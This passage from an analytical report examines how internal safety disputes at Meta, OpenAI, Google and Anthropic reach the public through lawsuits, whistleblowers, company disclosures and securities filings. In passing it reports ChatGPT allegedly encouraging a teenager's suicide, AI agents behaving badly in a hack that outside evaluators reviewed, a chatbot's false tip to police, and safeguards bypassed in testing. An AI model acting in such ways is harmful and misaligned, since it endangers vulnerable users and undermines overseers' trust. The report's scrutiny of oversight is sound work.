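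The messages appear to be authentic, but employees wrote them, so they are second-hand evidence about Zuckerberg. A Meta spokesman accused New Mexico of choosing documents selectively. He pointed out that the same papers showed Zuckerberg opposing explicit chats for younger users and romantic under-18 characters for adults. The specialists therefore seem to have won the argument about under-18 characters. Outsiders learned of the decisions, the disagreement and some of the reasons about two years after the dispute.

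A separate group of lawsuits, filed by American school districts and others, revealed older research. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who did so reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to internal documents quoted in a brief that became public in November 2025, and Meta ended the project.

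The school districts allege that Meta hid evidence of harm. One employee had written that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another compared staying silent about the results to what tobacco companies had done. Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

This objection may be fair, because people who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so and may expect to feel better. Outsiders can't tell from the plaintiffs' brief, since the plaintiffs chose the quotations. It took about five years for outsiders to learn the main result, the decision and that there had been a disagreement, and they learned Meta's reasons from its spokesman.

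### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it in 2024 over its move away from being a charity. The lawsuit has revealed a lot about the company's leaders but less about its safety tests.

The most relevant document is a 52-page memo by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, about Sam Altman, its chief executive. Sutskever wrote it for the company's independent directors. They dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week. A lawyer questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath in October 2025, and the transcript became public about a month later. The transcript quotes the memo's opening charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying".

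The transcript shows that Sutskever, the chief scientist, made this accusation, but not that it was true. He testified that much of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, another executive, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people concerned. The memo is mainly a complaint about management, but one of the disputes behind it involved safety, according to a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, could skip review by a safety board. When Murati asked the top lawyer, he denied having said so.

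Sutskever also testified that he sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared it would leak. This is better evidence for the chilling effect than most of what agencies offer. But he still wrote the warning down, and he was worried about a leak rather than a lawsuit.

### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

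The Raines' complaint relied on press reports for its account of the rushed tests, so it doesn't independently confirm what the Washington Post's anonymous sources had said. Plaintiffs write their complaint before discovery, when they have usually seen few of the company's documents. Better evidence may emerge if OpenAI's own test records appear in a public filing or at trial.

An earlier case ended before that could happen. In October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died, Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot companion company Character.AI. She alleged that Google's own research had found the underlying technology too dangerous to release. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims go ahead. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury will decide what Google's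 researchers found or whether anyone overruled them.

### What employees have brought out

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages before she left in 2021 and gave them to the Wall Street Journal and the Securities and Exchange Commission. One 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and it published annotated copies of some slides. Outsiders could therefore read Facebook's internal analysis and debate its meaning about two years after the research was done.

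Recent departures from AI companies have produced more publicity and fewer documents. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The posts gave one researcher's opinion, but no test result that anyone could check.

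Weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI allowed to examine its internal records of the hack. The groups' report revealed the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved.

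According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and Korbak wrote that the company had put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email, which she could still access from earlier work. OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns.

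Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because neither side has published evidence of what the three researchers did. Two documents emerged, the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety leaders and an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Both are about the firings and future policy, not a safety finding that managers rejected. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the episode may make other staff more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator. California's SB 53 protects some reports to officials, but outside evaluators are not officials.

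### What securities filings add

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business, but it can usually do so in general terms, such as a warning that its products may behave in unexpected ways. An investor would learn from this that models can fail, but not that an evaluator had got past the safeguards in 9 of 40 attempts.

The law forbids some misleading statements about risk. In 2015 Facebook learned that a researcher had improperly passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. For more than two years afterward, the company still described misuse of data in its filings as something that might happen. The SEC charged Facebook with misleading investors, and in July 2019 the company paid $100 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charges.

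Facebook's filings had not disclosed Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data, which press reports exposed in March 2018. In August 2019, Facebook and the attorney general of Washington, D.C., who was suing the company, released emails from September 2015 in which Facebook staff had called Cambridge Analytica "sketchy." A false statement in a filing therefore helps expose internal findings mostly by giving a regulator or a shareholder grounds to demand the documents behind it.

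### The cases together

| Case | Route | Time until publication | What outsiders received | How firm the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI's own account | About a week after release | Decision, outline of the analysis, disagreement, reasons | Company's admission |
| Claude's false tip, 2026 | Police statement and Anthropic's report | 83 days, or 11 after discovery | Analysis and the company's response | Company's account, with dates from police |
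| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Press, then OpenAI | Unclear, but before the planned release | Decision, reasons, very general analysis | Named official |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Press | Two months after launch | Disagreement | Anonymous sources |
| Meta's AI companions | Lawsuit | About two years | Decisions, disagreement, some reasons | Internal messages, partly second-hand |
| Project Mercury | Lawsuit | About five years | Headline result, decision, disagreement | Quotations chosen by plaintiffs |
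| Sutskever's memo | Lawsuit | About two years | Disagreement | Sworn testimony, partly second-hand |
| Google's research on chatbots | Lawsuit, settled | Not published | None of the four | Allegation |
| Instagram research | Employee | About two years | Analysis | Real slides, disputed meaning |
| Warnings about Cambridge Analytica | State lawsuit | About four years | Staff's concerns | Internal emails |

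These cases can't show how often AI companies overrule their specialists, because nobody can count the findings that never became public. OpenAI and Meta may appear repeatedly only because they attract more lawsuits and reporters or, in OpenAI's case, because it publishes more. A company missing from the table may rarely overrule its specialists, or its staff may not disclose the disputes.

The sample probably also makes the specialists seem right more often than they are. Lawsuits follow injuries, and OpenAI explained the GPT-4o decision because the update had gone wrong. If a tester objects to a model that then causes no trouble, nobody sues and the company has little reason to mention the objection. Mistaken warnings are therefore likely to stay private, as are warnings about harms that nobody has yet traced to a model.
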